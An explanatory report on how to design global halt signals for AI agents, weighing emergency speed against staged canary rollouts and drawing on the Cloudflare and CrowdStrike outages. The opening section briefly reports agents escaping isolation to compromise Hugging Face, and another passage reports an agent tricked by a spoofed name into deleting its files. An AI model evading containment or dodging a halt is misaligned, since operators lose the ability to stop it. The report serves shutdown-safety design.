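# Emergency speed versus staged rollout in global halt signals for AI agents

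## What is a global halt signal, and why is it hard to test on a few agents first?

A global halt signal is a command to stop every AI agent, or every agent of one kind, wherever it runs. Operators want one because agents act fast and in large numbers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt machines and AI systems, describes a test in July 2026 during which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That same month, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill, not yet law, that would require large AI companies to maintain a working way to shut down their systems. California's governor has asked experts to consider a mandatory shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom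 order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Vendors already sell such controls. In November 2026, CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in 2024, introduced an "AI Kill Switch" that gives customers quick control over access to AI models.

A kill switch is a built-in control that turns off one feature, component, model or agent without new software. A global halt signal triggers many kill switches at once. Software engineers normally test a change on a few machines before sending it to the rest. This approach works poorly for a halt signal, because the agents that have not yet received the command keep working while the engineers watch the first few.

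### What it means to stop an agent

Perez defines an agent as an AI system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. An ordinary chatbot describes actions, whereas an agent can take them because it has direct access to tools such as file systems, web browsers and outside services. An agent consists of a model, which produces text, including requests like "send this email", and a program around the model, which carries out those requests using the accounts and passwords it holds. The model cannot send anything by itself, and the program is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop the program whatever text the model produces.

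The mildest way to halt an agent is to refuse new model calls, the requests its program sends to the model for further instructions. The program may still carry out the instructions it already has. An operator can instead cut off the agent's tools, but Perez warns that the program may then retry, switch to another tool or route the task through a different channel.

Revoking an agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it into an account or service, goes further. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes legal controls under which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those an agent has passed down to sub-agents. One command can therefore cut off sub-agents that nobody had listed.

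The bluntest measure is to shut down the servers or cut their electricity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes this as relatively straightforward technically if the AI runs only in data centers. However, the program may start up again elsewhere, and a sudden power cut can destroy logs that investigators need. None of the methods on this list can undo a sent message or a completed payment.

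Halts differ in reach as well as method. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. Stopping everything everywhere is far harder, because different firms control the models, the programs and the servers. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and a worldwide one almost impossible. In practice, "global" usually means everything that one operator or vendor can reach. That can still include every user of a model, as in a case from June 2026 that Perez describes. A US export-control order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality,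 so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### How engineers test a change in stages

A staged rollout sends a change to a small part of a system first and widens it in steps while engineers watch for faults. The small first group is called the canary. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, calls the rest of the system the control, because engineers compare the two. The canary catches faults that laboratory tests miss, because test environments never match the live system exactly. In Google's experience, new software and new configuration set off a majority of incidents. In the chapter's example, a release makes 20% of the requests it handles fail. Sending it first to a canary that handles 5% of the traffic limits the failures to 1% of all requests, and engineers still learn of the fault.

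The team then waits, because some defects appear only under heavy load and some measurements, such as the length of a queue, take time to change. A typical pipeline at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, waits at least one hour after the change reaches its first single server or similar unit, at least 12 hours after the first regional wave, and two to four hours after each later wave. A change therefore needs at least 13 hours to get past its first region. Graphite, a maker of software tools, quotes these waiting times from an article by the AWS engineer Clare Liguori, which AWS announced in *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020). Other teams move faster. A canary rollout should finish in minutes or hours, according to *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website.

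A health check, an automatic measurement such as an error rate, then determines whether the rollout continues. It catches harm that no engineer is looking at, but its limits have to be strict enough to stop bad changes and loose enough to let good ones through.

If the canary passes, the change goes through increasingly large stages, which AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* calls waves. These catch faults that appear only in one place, on one type of machine or at one level of traffic. If a check fails at any point, a rollback restores the previous version, which shortens the time the fault can do damage.

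Halt commands complicate this routine in two ways. First, the usual error rates would count a working halt as an outage, because agents that obey the command stop responding. The test instead has to check that the chosen agents stopped and that nothing else did. Second, the sample may not be representative. Google advises that a canary should be large enough, and run long enough, to represent the whole, but a canary of idle agents would reveal little about what happens when a halt interrupts an agent halfway through a bank transfer.

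### What happens when instructions do not arrive

A network fault can stop a halt command from reaching its target, and a garbled command may arrive unreadable. Designers have to decide beforehand what the machine does in either case.

A system that fails open carries on without the check. When the ticket machine in a parking garage breaks and the barrier stays up, cars drive in unchecked. A system that fails closed stops. An elevator's brake needs electricity to stay released, so a power cut clamps it and holds the elevator in place. A system that fails stale uses the last good instructions, like a navigation app that loses its signal and keeps guiding the driver with the last traffic map.

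For agents, failing open means that a broken connection can defeat the halt. Stephen Bigelow, writing for TechTarget, therefore recommends that an agent drop into a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its controls. A lease builds the same choice into normal operation by giving the agent a permission to run that expires unless someone renews it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described a version for data-center chips to Hall, in which the system operates only if a message arrives every minute. If agents fail closed, however, a fault in the controls can cause a global halt that nobody ordered. Failing stale avoids that, but an agent will keep running through a lost connection if its last good instruction was "continue".

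### Where speed and testing collide

Engineers halting a fleet of 10,000 possibly dangerous agents might send the command to a canary group of 100 first. If they watch that group for ten minutes before halting the rest, the other 9,900 agents run for a combined 1,650 more hours. Some of that activity may be harmless, but some may be what the halt was meant to stop. Agents that can communicate, as OpenAI's did, might also learn that a halt is under way.

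The alternative is an emergency path, which skips the stages and sends a change to every machine at once. This shortens the propagation time, the time from sending a command until it takes effect on the last machine it is meant for. But it also increases the blast radius, the share of a system that one faulty change can damage, from 100 agents to all 10,000. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web, caused outages in 2019 and twice in late 2025 by sending protective updates everywhere at once, as did CrowdStrike in 2024.

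A halt has three parts that engineers can test at different times, so the choice is not a simple trade-off between safety and speed.

The halt code is the software that stops an agent when the halt signal arrives. It should sit outside the model's own reasoning, as TechTarget advises, so that the agent cannot ignore the signal. Engineers can write it months before an emergency and roll it out in stages like any other software.

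The halt message is the data that triggers the code, such as a signed instruction to stop every agent of a certain version. Engineers can test the format and the signature check in advance, but the list of targets may not exist until the emergency begins. A bad message can do harm even when the code works correctly. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

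The halt decision is the judgment that agents need to be stopped. People can practice it in drills and review it afterwards, but Nitzberg pointed out that during an incident they may have to act before they have all the information. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, lists what responders would need to find out, including where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how anyone will verify that it worked. Some organizations settle part of the decision beforehand. Axios reported that OpenAI's responders must pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

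The U.S. House of Representatives bill makes a similar distinction. It would require a company to maintain the capability to stop its system at all times. The Secretary of Homeland Security would separately order the company to use that capability after a finding that a serious incident had occurred. The company would then have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government would check.

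### Defective halts and false halts

A defective halt has an error in its code or message that makes it break things it was not meant to touch or fail to stop what it was meant to stop. A false halt works as designed, but the decision to issue it was wrong because nobody needed it.

A canary can expose a defective halt. If 100 agents receive the command and 30 keep running, or stopping them takes down a payment system, engineers learn of the problem before the other 9,900 receive it. But a canary is almost useless for catching a false halt, because seeing 100 agents stop cleanly doesn't show whether the fleet was dangerous. A needless halt will therefore pass every stage of a rollout. The only remedies are better evidence before the decision and a quick way to reverse the halt afterward.

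False halts can cause harm. Anyone may press the emergency button on an escalator, and Perez notes that a needless press can injure riders because the steps stop at once. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that such a switch could disrupt daily work around the world. Failing to halt when necessary can also cause harm. In February 2026, a man lay caught in an escalator near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed a marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

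### Two positions

Some engineers hold that a stop must never wait. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, provides that the stop function "shall override all other functions" and that a single human action starts it. Bigelow argues in TechTarget that the same principle applies to agents, since they act at computer speed and a kill switch must work within fractions of a second. The best argument for this view is that much of what agents do cannot be undone. Perez gives the example of a trading agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. A mistaken halt, by contrast, usually causes a delay, and the operator can restart the agents. The House bill also favors speed, since a company could ask for a shutdown order to be reconsidered but would have to obey it in the meantime.

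That argument assumes that stopping is safe, which is mostly true of an escalator. But abruptly stopping a chemical plant can cause the toxic gas release that the operators were trying to prevent, so they must shut it down in a fixed order. Agents that run payments or power grids may be more like the chemical plant.

The opposing view is that no change should reach every system at once. One of AWS's most important rules for its own deployments is to avoid changing several Availability Zones, the separate groups of data centers within a region, at the same time. Google points out that a release that goes everywhere instantly takes its defects everywhere too. This reasoning applies to any change, whatever its purpose, including a halt command. A halt command may even be riskier than most changes, because people send it rarely, in a hurry, and to machinery in the path of every agent.

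But AWS and Google developed their staged rollout practices mainly for new software, where a day's delay does little harm. Taking thirteen hours to be careful makes no sense when agents are breaking into another company.

Advocates of speed and advocates of staged rollout are both right about the cases they have in mind, but they disagree about which of those cases a halt for AI agents resembles. Settling the disagreement requires knowing how often emergency commands are defective, how much harm agents do in each minute of waiting, and how much of a halt engineers can test before anyone needs it. Can engineers test a halt on a small group of agents first and still have it reach every agent within seconds?

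## Why did fast protective updates take down Cloudflare in 2019 and November 2025?

Cloudflare runs servers in hundreds of cities. When someone visits a customer's website, the request goes first to a nearby Cloudflare server, which filters out attacks and then either answers from a stored copy or passes the request to the website's own machines. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that roughly 20% of websites use Cloudflare's services. If Cloudflare's servers fail, visitors see an error page even when the website itself is working.

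That happened across the network for 27 minutes on July 2, 2019, and for about three hours on November 18, 2025. Both times Cloudflare had sent its servers new data for recognizing hostile traffic, and the data reached all of them before anyone noticed that it was faulty. The data had much in common with a halt message. It was small, it came from one central source, and software already running on every machine acted on it at once. (All times below are in UTC.)

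### Reaching every server in seconds

Cloudflare's distribution system, Quicksilver, carries settings, firewall rules and customers' small programs, but not the company's own software. Every server keeps its own copy of the data because, as Plouviez explains in *Introducing Quicksilver*, a data center must keep serving visitors even if it loses contact with central control. One data center collects all the changes and numbers them in order, so a server that receives change 25 right after change 23 can detect a missing change. Servers fetch the changes from intermediate machines, which fetch them from machines at the top. To reduce the load on disks, Quicksilver combines the changes from each half-second into a single write. Engineers monitor delays by writing a regular time signal at the top and measuring how late it arrives at each server.

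In 2019 Quicksilver distributed about 350 changes a second, and 99% of changes reached every machine in the world within 2.29 seconds. These figures come from *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), the company's full account of the first outage. A company that controls its own machines can therefore deliver a stop command worldwide in a few seconds. Quicksilver also checks that a change arrives complete, in order and in the right database, but a change can pass all of these checks and still crash the software that reads it.

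### The firewall rule of July 2, 2019

Cloudflare released its own software much more slowly. A new version went first to a site named DOG, which only employees used, and then to PIG, which handled a small share of the traffic from non-paying customers. It then went to three canary sites in different parts of the world, which also served paying customers, and finally to the rest of the network. This process took hours or days. Graham-Cumming, the chief technology officer, wrote that Cloudflare frequently caught problems at the employee site before they affected any customer.

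The rules of the web application firewall, which compares incoming requests with the patterns of known attacks, skipped these stages by design. When researchers find a flaw in widely used software, someone often publishes a working demonstration of the attack soon afterward, and website owners need time to install a fix. A firewall rule can block the attack in the meantime. In May 2019 Cloudflare used the fast route to protect customers from a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and saw a huge spike in attempts to exploit it soon after the flaw became public. The team handled 476 requests for rule changes in 60 days, about one every three hours.

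The July 2 change was a minor update to the firewall's rules against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a hostile script in a web page so that visitors' browsers run it. An engineer merged the approved change at 13:31. By 13:37 an automatic system had built the rules and was testing them on a huge collection of sample requests to check that the firewall blocked the bad ones and let the good ones through. No test measured processor use, and the new rule did not make the tests run longer. At 13:42 the system began sending the rule to every server.

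### How one rule used up the processors

The rule contained a regular expression, a compact notation for describing a pattern of text. A dot stands for any character, and a star after it means any number of them, including none. The part that caused the trouble was essentially `.*.*=.*`, which means anything, then anything again, then an equals sign, then anything. The second `.*` doesn't change what the pattern matches, but it creates a lot of extra work because the matching program has to try different ways of dividing the text between the first two.

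Suppose the text is `x=x`. The first `.*` takes as much as it can, which is all three characters. The second `.*` takes nothing, and no character remains to match the equals sign, so the attempt fails. The program then backtracks, meaning it returns to an earlier choice and tries the next option. It shortens the first `.*` to `x=` and lets the second take the final `x`, which again leaves nothing to match the equals sign. It then tries the second `.*` with nothing, but the next character is an `x`. So it shortens the first `.*` to `x` and tries the second with `=x`, then `=`, then nothing. Now the next character is the equals sign, which matches, and the last `.*` takes the remaining `x`.

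Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps for this three-character text. With two x's after the equals sign the count is 33, with three it is 45, and with twenty it is 555. These counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the equals sign. The program tries almost every pair of stopping points for the first and second `.*`, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. By this formula, a thousand x's would take about a million steps. Text without an equals sign takes even more steps, because the program has to try every possibility before it gives up. Twenty x's alone take 4,067 steps.

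All the Cloudflare servers that handled web traffic ran the rule, and their processors reached nearly 100% usage. Visitors got error pages because the machines that received their requests could no longer reach the programs that answered them.

Better matching methods had existed for decades. In 1968 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described one that reads each character once and tracks every point in the pattern that the text so far could have reached. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. After the outage, Cloudflare decided to switch to a matching program that guarantees this kind of running time. It also restored a safeguard against excessive processor use, which engineers had removed by mistake a few weeks before the outage while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time.

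Cloudflare released the new rule in "simulate" mode, in which the firewall applies a rule to real traffic and records the matches but lets every request through. Engineers use this mode to learn how often a rule mistakes ordinary visitors for attackers before they let it block anything. The firewall still has to check requests against the rule in simulate mode, and on July 2 that checking caused the outage.

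A rehearsal of a global halt could go wrong in the same way. An operator might send all agents a practice command that their programs read, verify and log without stopping. This would test whether the command selects the right agents, but the code that reads and verifies it would actually run on every agent. The rehearsal should therefore start with a small group.

### The off switch that ended the 2019 outage

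An automatic test of the firewall raised the first alarm three minutes after deployment, and many more alarms followed. Cloudflare (2019) reported the same day that traffic fell by 82% at the worst point. Some staff suspected a new kind of attack, but the engineers dropped that theory at 14:00, when live data from one machine showed that the firewall was using up the processors.

At 14:02 someone proposed a "global terminate", which disables a single component on all of Cloudflare's servers worldwide. Cloudflare had already built this kill switch, but the engineers needed another five minutes to reach it. They normally logged in to the internal control panel through Access, a Cloudflare product that ran on the failed network. Some later found that a security feature had also disabled their credentials because they rarely used the panel. Other internal tools were unavailable too. There was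 an emergency way around the login, but the staff had little practice with it.

A team member triggered the switch at 14:07, and by 14:09 traffic and processor use had returned to normal worldwide. Cloudflare's usual process for rolling back a rule would have been slower because it required running the full firewall build twice.

The faulty rule that caused the outage and the terminate command that ended it both went everywhere at once. The rule gave every server new work to do, whereas the command removed a component that the servers could do without. The effects of removing something are often easier to predict than those of adding something, but removal isn't always safe. According to Cloudflare (2025), another of its outages, on December 5, 2025, began when engineers switched off an internal testing tool.

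Turning off the firewall also left customers without its managed rules for 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working. Once the immediate damage had stopped, the engineers took the time to run a canary test of the repair in a single city, on part of the traffic, after moving paying customers' traffic elsewhere. They turned the firewall back on worldwide at 14:52.

### The bot file of November 18, 2025

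Cloudflare called the November 2025 outage its worst since 2019. The outage disrupted ChatGPT, Claude, X, Spotify, Zoom and thousands of other sites, according to Gergely Orosz's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*.

The November 2025 outage began in Bot Management, a Cloudflare product that scores how likely a request is to come from an automated program. Customers use the score to decide which bots to admit. A machine-learning model calculates it from about 60 traits of the request, called features, and each server needs a file that lists them. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and published it to its whole network because the people who run hostile bots change their tactics quickly (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

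To build the file, a program queried a database for the column names in a table of features. The database stored its data across many machines, in underlying tables in a section called `r0`. Users queried a combined table in a section called `default`. They already had indirect access to the underlying tables, but when they requested a list of columns, they saw only those in `default`.

At 11:05 engineers deployed a change to these permissions to make the database safer. Queries had been running under a shared system account. The engineers wanted each query to run under the account of the user who made it, so that the database could set limits for individual users and one bad query would not affect everyone else. As part of this work, they gave users explicit access to the tables in `r0`. The program that built the bot file had never specified which section to read, so it now received columns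 from both, and the file filled up with duplicates.

Prince, the company's chief executive, wrote that the file doubled in size but also that it held more than 200 features, which would be more than triple the starting count of about 60. Only the count of more than 200 explains the crash, because the software accepted at most 200.

The 200-feature limit let the bot module reserve memory in advance, which made it faster and capped its memory use. When a longer file arrived, the code that checked the limit returned an error. The next piece of code called `unwrap` on the result. Programmers use this instruction in the programming language Rust when an operation should always succeed, and it crashes the program if the operation has failed. Visitors then got an error page for any request that needed a bot score.

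In 2019 the firewall had lost its safeguard against runaway processor use. In 2025 the bot module enforced a limit on its input file, but nobody had planned what a server should do when a file exceeded it. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes failures in protective parts as a common pattern in systems that are already reliable. These parts prevent far more harm than they cause, but they add complexity, and the remaining failures increasingly start there. The article also warns against blaming a sloppy programmer, since Cloudflare's account does not record what the programmer was thinking. The limit was more than three times the normal number of entries, and Cloudflare produced the file itself, so the limit may well have looked impossible to reach.

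### Why the network kept failing and recovering

The engineers were updating the database permissions gradually, so at first only part of the database had the new ones. The query ran every five minutes, and it produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part and a good file otherwise. Either way, the file went to the whole network within seconds. Servers that had failed recovered when a good file arrived, then failed again with the next bad one. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which draws on the network-monitoring company's own measurements, gives the example of a website that could load at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and load again at 11:45. Eventually the whole database had the new permissions, so every file was bad and the network stayed down.

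The database change was itself rolled out in stages. This limited how many database machines had the new permissions but not the damage, because one updated machine could supply a file to every server in the world. A staged update to a halt system can fail in the same way. Suppose an operator updates one in ten of the machines that issue halt commands. If each machine can address the whole fleet, a fault in one can affect every agent, although the operator may expect it to affect only a tenth of them.

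The gradual change also misled the people diagnosing the fault. Internal errors do not usually clear up by themselves and then return, so the pattern looked like an attack. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that floods its targets with traffic. By coincidence, the company's public status page also went down, although it did not run on Cloudflare's network, and this led some of the team to think that someone was attacking both. Surfing Complexity notes that faults which come and go are generally much harder to diagnose than faults with steady symptoms.

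An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors. Until 13:05 the engineers concentrated on Workers KV, a storage service that was failing because it depended on the crashing servers. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and finished testing an old one. They put the old file into the distribution queue by hand and restarted the server software, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

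Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare*, a critique of the company's report, points out that the engineers could have copied back an older file at any point but lacked the information to know that this was the remedy. Orosz thinks that logging the error explicitly, with an alert when such errors spiked, could have saved an hour or two. An emergency stop for AI agents would depend on the same kind of information, because a command that travels in two seconds is of little use if operators need two hours to find out which component to stop.

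Logging in was again a problem. The login page of Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots. When Turnstile failed, most customers could not log in, and some who wanted to move their websites off Cloudflare were unable to. After the 2019 outage, the company had set out to create an emergency way of taking the dashboard off its own network. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan from that December, acknowledges that security systems also kept staff from the tools they needed. Once the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard, which did not fully recover until about 15:30.

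### Two ways of failing on the same file

Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of its server software, FL, to a newer one, FL2, and the bad file broke both. FL2 returned errors. FL kept serving pages but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. Customers on FL who did not use the score were not affected.

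FL2 had in effect failed closed. FL does not fit the usual categories, because it kept running but returned a wrong answer, whose consequences depended on how each customer used it. The engineers judged this the lesser harm, and around 13:05 they moved Workers KV and Access back to an earlier version of the server software. But a wrong answer is also harder to detect, and a health check that counted error pages would have shown nothing unusual on FL.

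According to Code Orange, Cloudflare could have contained the fault at two points. The code that read the file could have rejected it and used tested default values. When the bot module failed, the server software could have let visitors through with a passable guess in place of a bot score. The servers could also have failed stale, meaning they would have kept using the last good file. Their bot data would then have been a few hours old by the time engineers fixed the problem.

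Failing open has further drawbacks, which some customers discovered when they bypassed Cloudflare by changing their entries in the internet's address system to send visitors directly to their own machines. ThousandEyes recorded the first of these changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. The websites came back, but they lost Cloudflare's filtering, and some were slower for distant visitors. For X, the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several prominent sites had gone without the filtering during a window of about eight hours, and that attackers could have seen the change in the public address records. Turner did not report a confirmed break-in, but one company he was working with saw a huge increase in log entries and was still trying to separate attacks from noise.

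### Would a canary have helped, and was there time for one?

The 2025 outage lasted much longer than the one in 2019, mainly because the engineers took longer to find the cause.

| | July 2, 2019 | November 18, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the update | Detect hostile scripts in web requests | Detect automated visitors |
| First effects to first alarm | About 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| First alarm to identifying the cause | 15 minutes | About 2 hours |
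| Identifying the cause to applying the remedy | 7 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Remedy | Switch off the firewall rules worldwide | Send out an older file and restart the server software |
| Remedy to recovery | 2 minutes | Most traffic almost at once, the last services after more than 2.5 hours |

Code Orange reports that the 2025 outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but the times in Prince's account, 11:28 to 14:30, span just over three hours.

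A canary would almost certainly have exposed the 2019 rule, which exhausted processors wherever it ran and set off alarms within three minutes. On the DOG site, the rule would have affected only Cloudflare's employees, and even a ten-minute pause there would have kept it from reaching any customer.

The bot file would have failed just as visibly on a few servers running FL2. On servers running FL, the engineers would have had to watch the bot scores as well as the error rate. Because a new file comes out every five minutes, each test has to finish in less time than that, or engineers have to run several tests at once. They also have to test every file, because a good file at 11:35 is no evidence that the next one is good. These files can't wait the hours or days that Cloudflare allows for software, but a one-minute test would have been enough to catch a file that crashed servers when they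 loaded it. The engineers could also have caught this fault without live traffic, by having a program count the features and refuse to publish any file with more than 200. Cloudflare completed a set of reforms in 2026 and now expects that it would catch the same file before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic.

There was time for such tests because neither update was urgent. Graham-Cumming's list of causes describes the 2019 rule as a non-emergency change, and since the rule ran in simulate mode, deploying it quickly could not have blocked any attacks. The bot file is less clear. Prince considers it critical to update the file often and fast, which is surely right over days or weeks. But he does not link the November 18 file to any particular new attack, and the engineers ended the outage by restoring an older one. Both updates took the fast route because firewall rules and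 bot files always did, without anyone having to decide that these two could not wait.

In 2019, Cloudflare resolved to send firewall rules through the same stages as its software, while keeping an emergency path for active attacks. Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview* describes the same division in its current practice. New rules normally spend a week only logging the requests they match before they act on them, but Cloudflare can release a rule outside this cycle when a new vulnerability appears. The week of logging tests for false alarms. It would not have prevented the 2019 outage on its own, because a rule that only logs still has to run.

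However, the 2019 decision concerned firewall rules, and the 2025 outage came from a different kind of data on the same fast system. Code Orange reports that Cloudflare had not applied its staged method to configuration changes, which include updates to the bot file. It concludes that being able to change the whole network almost instantly is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

Fast updates rarely failed. One of the 476 firewall changes in those 60 days took down the network, and before that Cloudflare had gone six years without a global outage. Bot Management produces a file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. Any single fast update was therefore very unlikely to cause an outage, and Cloudflare had outages partly because it sent so many updates. Global halts would be much rarer, so there would be fewer chances for one to go wrong, but the people sending them would also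 have less practice. The nearest equivalent in Cloudflare's history is the SharePoint rule of May 2019, which Graham-Cumming cites as a success. Engineers released it quickly because attackers were about to exploit a flaw.

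## Why did a CrowdStrike update crash millions of computers in 2024?

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that companies install on their computers to detect and block attacks. On July 19, 2024, it sent a small data file to computers running Falcon on Windows, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Those that had already crashed generally could not run long enough to download a corrected file. At Cloudflare, by contrast, most traffic returned within minutes once engineers reversed the faulty change.

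### A security program inside the kernel

CrowdStrike calls the part of Falcon that runs on each computer the sensor. It monitors program launches and file changes for patterns that suggest an attack, and can stop a program that matches one. Part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which manages memory and hardware for every other program. Ordinary applications run outside the kernel, in user mode, so if one crashes, Windows closes it and keeps running. Kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), so a serious fault there crashes the whole computer.

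CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* gives the company's reasons for accepting that risk. A kernel driver starts before ordinary programs, so it can catch malware that loads while the computer boots. It is harder for intruders to switch off, even if they have administrator rights. It can also detect activity that user-mode programs would miss or could not examine fast enough, including the file writes of some ransomware.

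### Two routes to the same sensor

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose which machines ran the latest version and which stayed one or two versions behind.

CrowdStrike released Rapid Response Content differently. This data specified what the existing software should look for, and CrowdStrike delivered it in "channel files" that it updated several times a day. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes an automatic check before publication but no canary release or staged rollout. Customers' version settings did not apply to this data, so a company that kept its most important servers two versions behind still received new channel files at the same time as everyone else.

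### Twenty inputs for twenty-one fields

Each channel file relies on a template type, which is like a blank form built into the sensor software. CrowdStrike's engineers fill in the form with the patterns they want to detect, and the completed form is called a template instance. On February 28, 2024, sensor version 7.11 introduced a template type for attacks that use named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data.

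CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this template type listed 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 inputs to compare with them. This did no harm for nearly five months because every template instance had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor did not need to look at the 21st input. On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more template instances, and one of them had a specific pattern in the 21st field.

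The sensor stored its 20 inputs as a list of memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. The new pattern made it fetch the 21st address. The sensor's Content Interpreter is written in C++, a programming language that does not automatically stop a program from reading past the end of such a list. The interpreter therefore read whatever number was in the next slot of memory, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and treated that number as an address.

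The code checked whether the address was zero, which usually indicates a missing value. The leftover number passed this check but did not point to valid memory. When the driver tried to read from that address, Windows shut the computer down with a blue error screen. Windows does this because a faulty kernel component may already have corrupted the memory of other programs. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from errors in its content, but a kernel driver cannot catch this kind of error.

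The sensor accepted the file because it was correctly formed. The crash happened the next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe. This could happen without an attack, since ordinary programs also use named pipes. A test that only loaded the file could have missed the fault.

### Five checks with the same blind spot

The mismatch got past every check between the design of the template type and the July release.

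| Check | What it examined | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor software | Whether the code compiled | No step compared the number of fields with the number of inputs |
| Automated tests during development | 12 cases chosen to represent normal use | Every case had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on March 5 | Performance under load | The test content matched any value |
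| Four releases to customers, March 5 to April 24 | Real use | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Content Validator on July 19 | The new content against the written definition | The definition promised 21 inputs |

The Content Validator, which inspects channel files before publication, passed the new content because it matched the definition, but the definition did not match the sensor. The Stack criticized CrowdStrike for relying on this validator instead of testing how updates behaved on actual computers.

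CrowdStrike released the July content because it trusted the validator, the March stress test and the earlier successful releases. None of the three had made the sensor read a 21st input, so together they gave little more assurance than any one alone.

Drills for a global halt could create the same false confidence. Suppose an operator rehearses every month with a message that stops all agents in a test group and leaves the "model version" field blank. Even a hundred successful drills would not test a message that fills in that field, and the first such message might go out in a real emergency. To prevent this, the drills would have to use a specific value in every field at least once.

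### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27. It could affect Windows computers running sensor version 7.11 or later that were online between those times. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Many belonged to companies that run critical services. VentureBeat (2025) cites 5,078 canceled flights and an insurance estimate of $5.4 billion in losses for the 500 largest US companies alone.

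If the 8.5 million computers were affected at an even rate over the 78 minutes, that was about 109,000 a minute. At that rate, a team that diagnosed the fault in ten minutes would still have been too late for roughly a million machines.

The sensor saved the channel file to the computer's disk. When a crashed computer restarted, the driver loaded early, read the same file and crashed the machine again. The corrected file was available online, but the computer usually went down before it could fetch it. Microsoft's own crash reports for the day show more than 4 million crashes on more than 2 million machines, as Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage* notes. That is about two crashes per machine, which fits this cycle. (The reports cover only customers who share such data with Microsoft, so they do not contradict the estimate of 8.5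 million.)

Technicians often had to visit each computer, start it in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. BornCity's *Microsoft's analysis of the CrowdStrike incident and recommendations* adds that BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, can make this harder by requiring a recovery key before anyone can reach the files. Microsoft published repair scripts and assigned hundreds of engineers to help. According to a CrowdStrike notice reprinted by Intelligent Tech Channels, the company also found that listing the file as known to be harmful could automatically fix some machines that had a strong network connection.

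Many customers recovered within hours. By the evening of July 29, more than ten days after the withdrawal, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. It includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so it does not show what share of the crashed computers were working again.

A halt command could be equally hard to undo. If an agent's program saves the command and obeys it at startup, before contacting its controller, it will stop again every time someone restarts it. The operator can't revive it with a "resume" message because no program will be running to receive one. The part that receives messages therefore has to keep working after a halt, or the operator needs another way to reach the machine.

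### Is data safer to send than code?

CrowdStrike has repeatedly stressed that channel files are configuration data, not code. A channel file cannot add new abilities to the sensor, and the *Tech Analysis* says the driver contains no general-purpose interpreter that could run a program hidden in such a file. If engineers have tested the code thoroughly, it seems reasonable to let the data change faster than the code.

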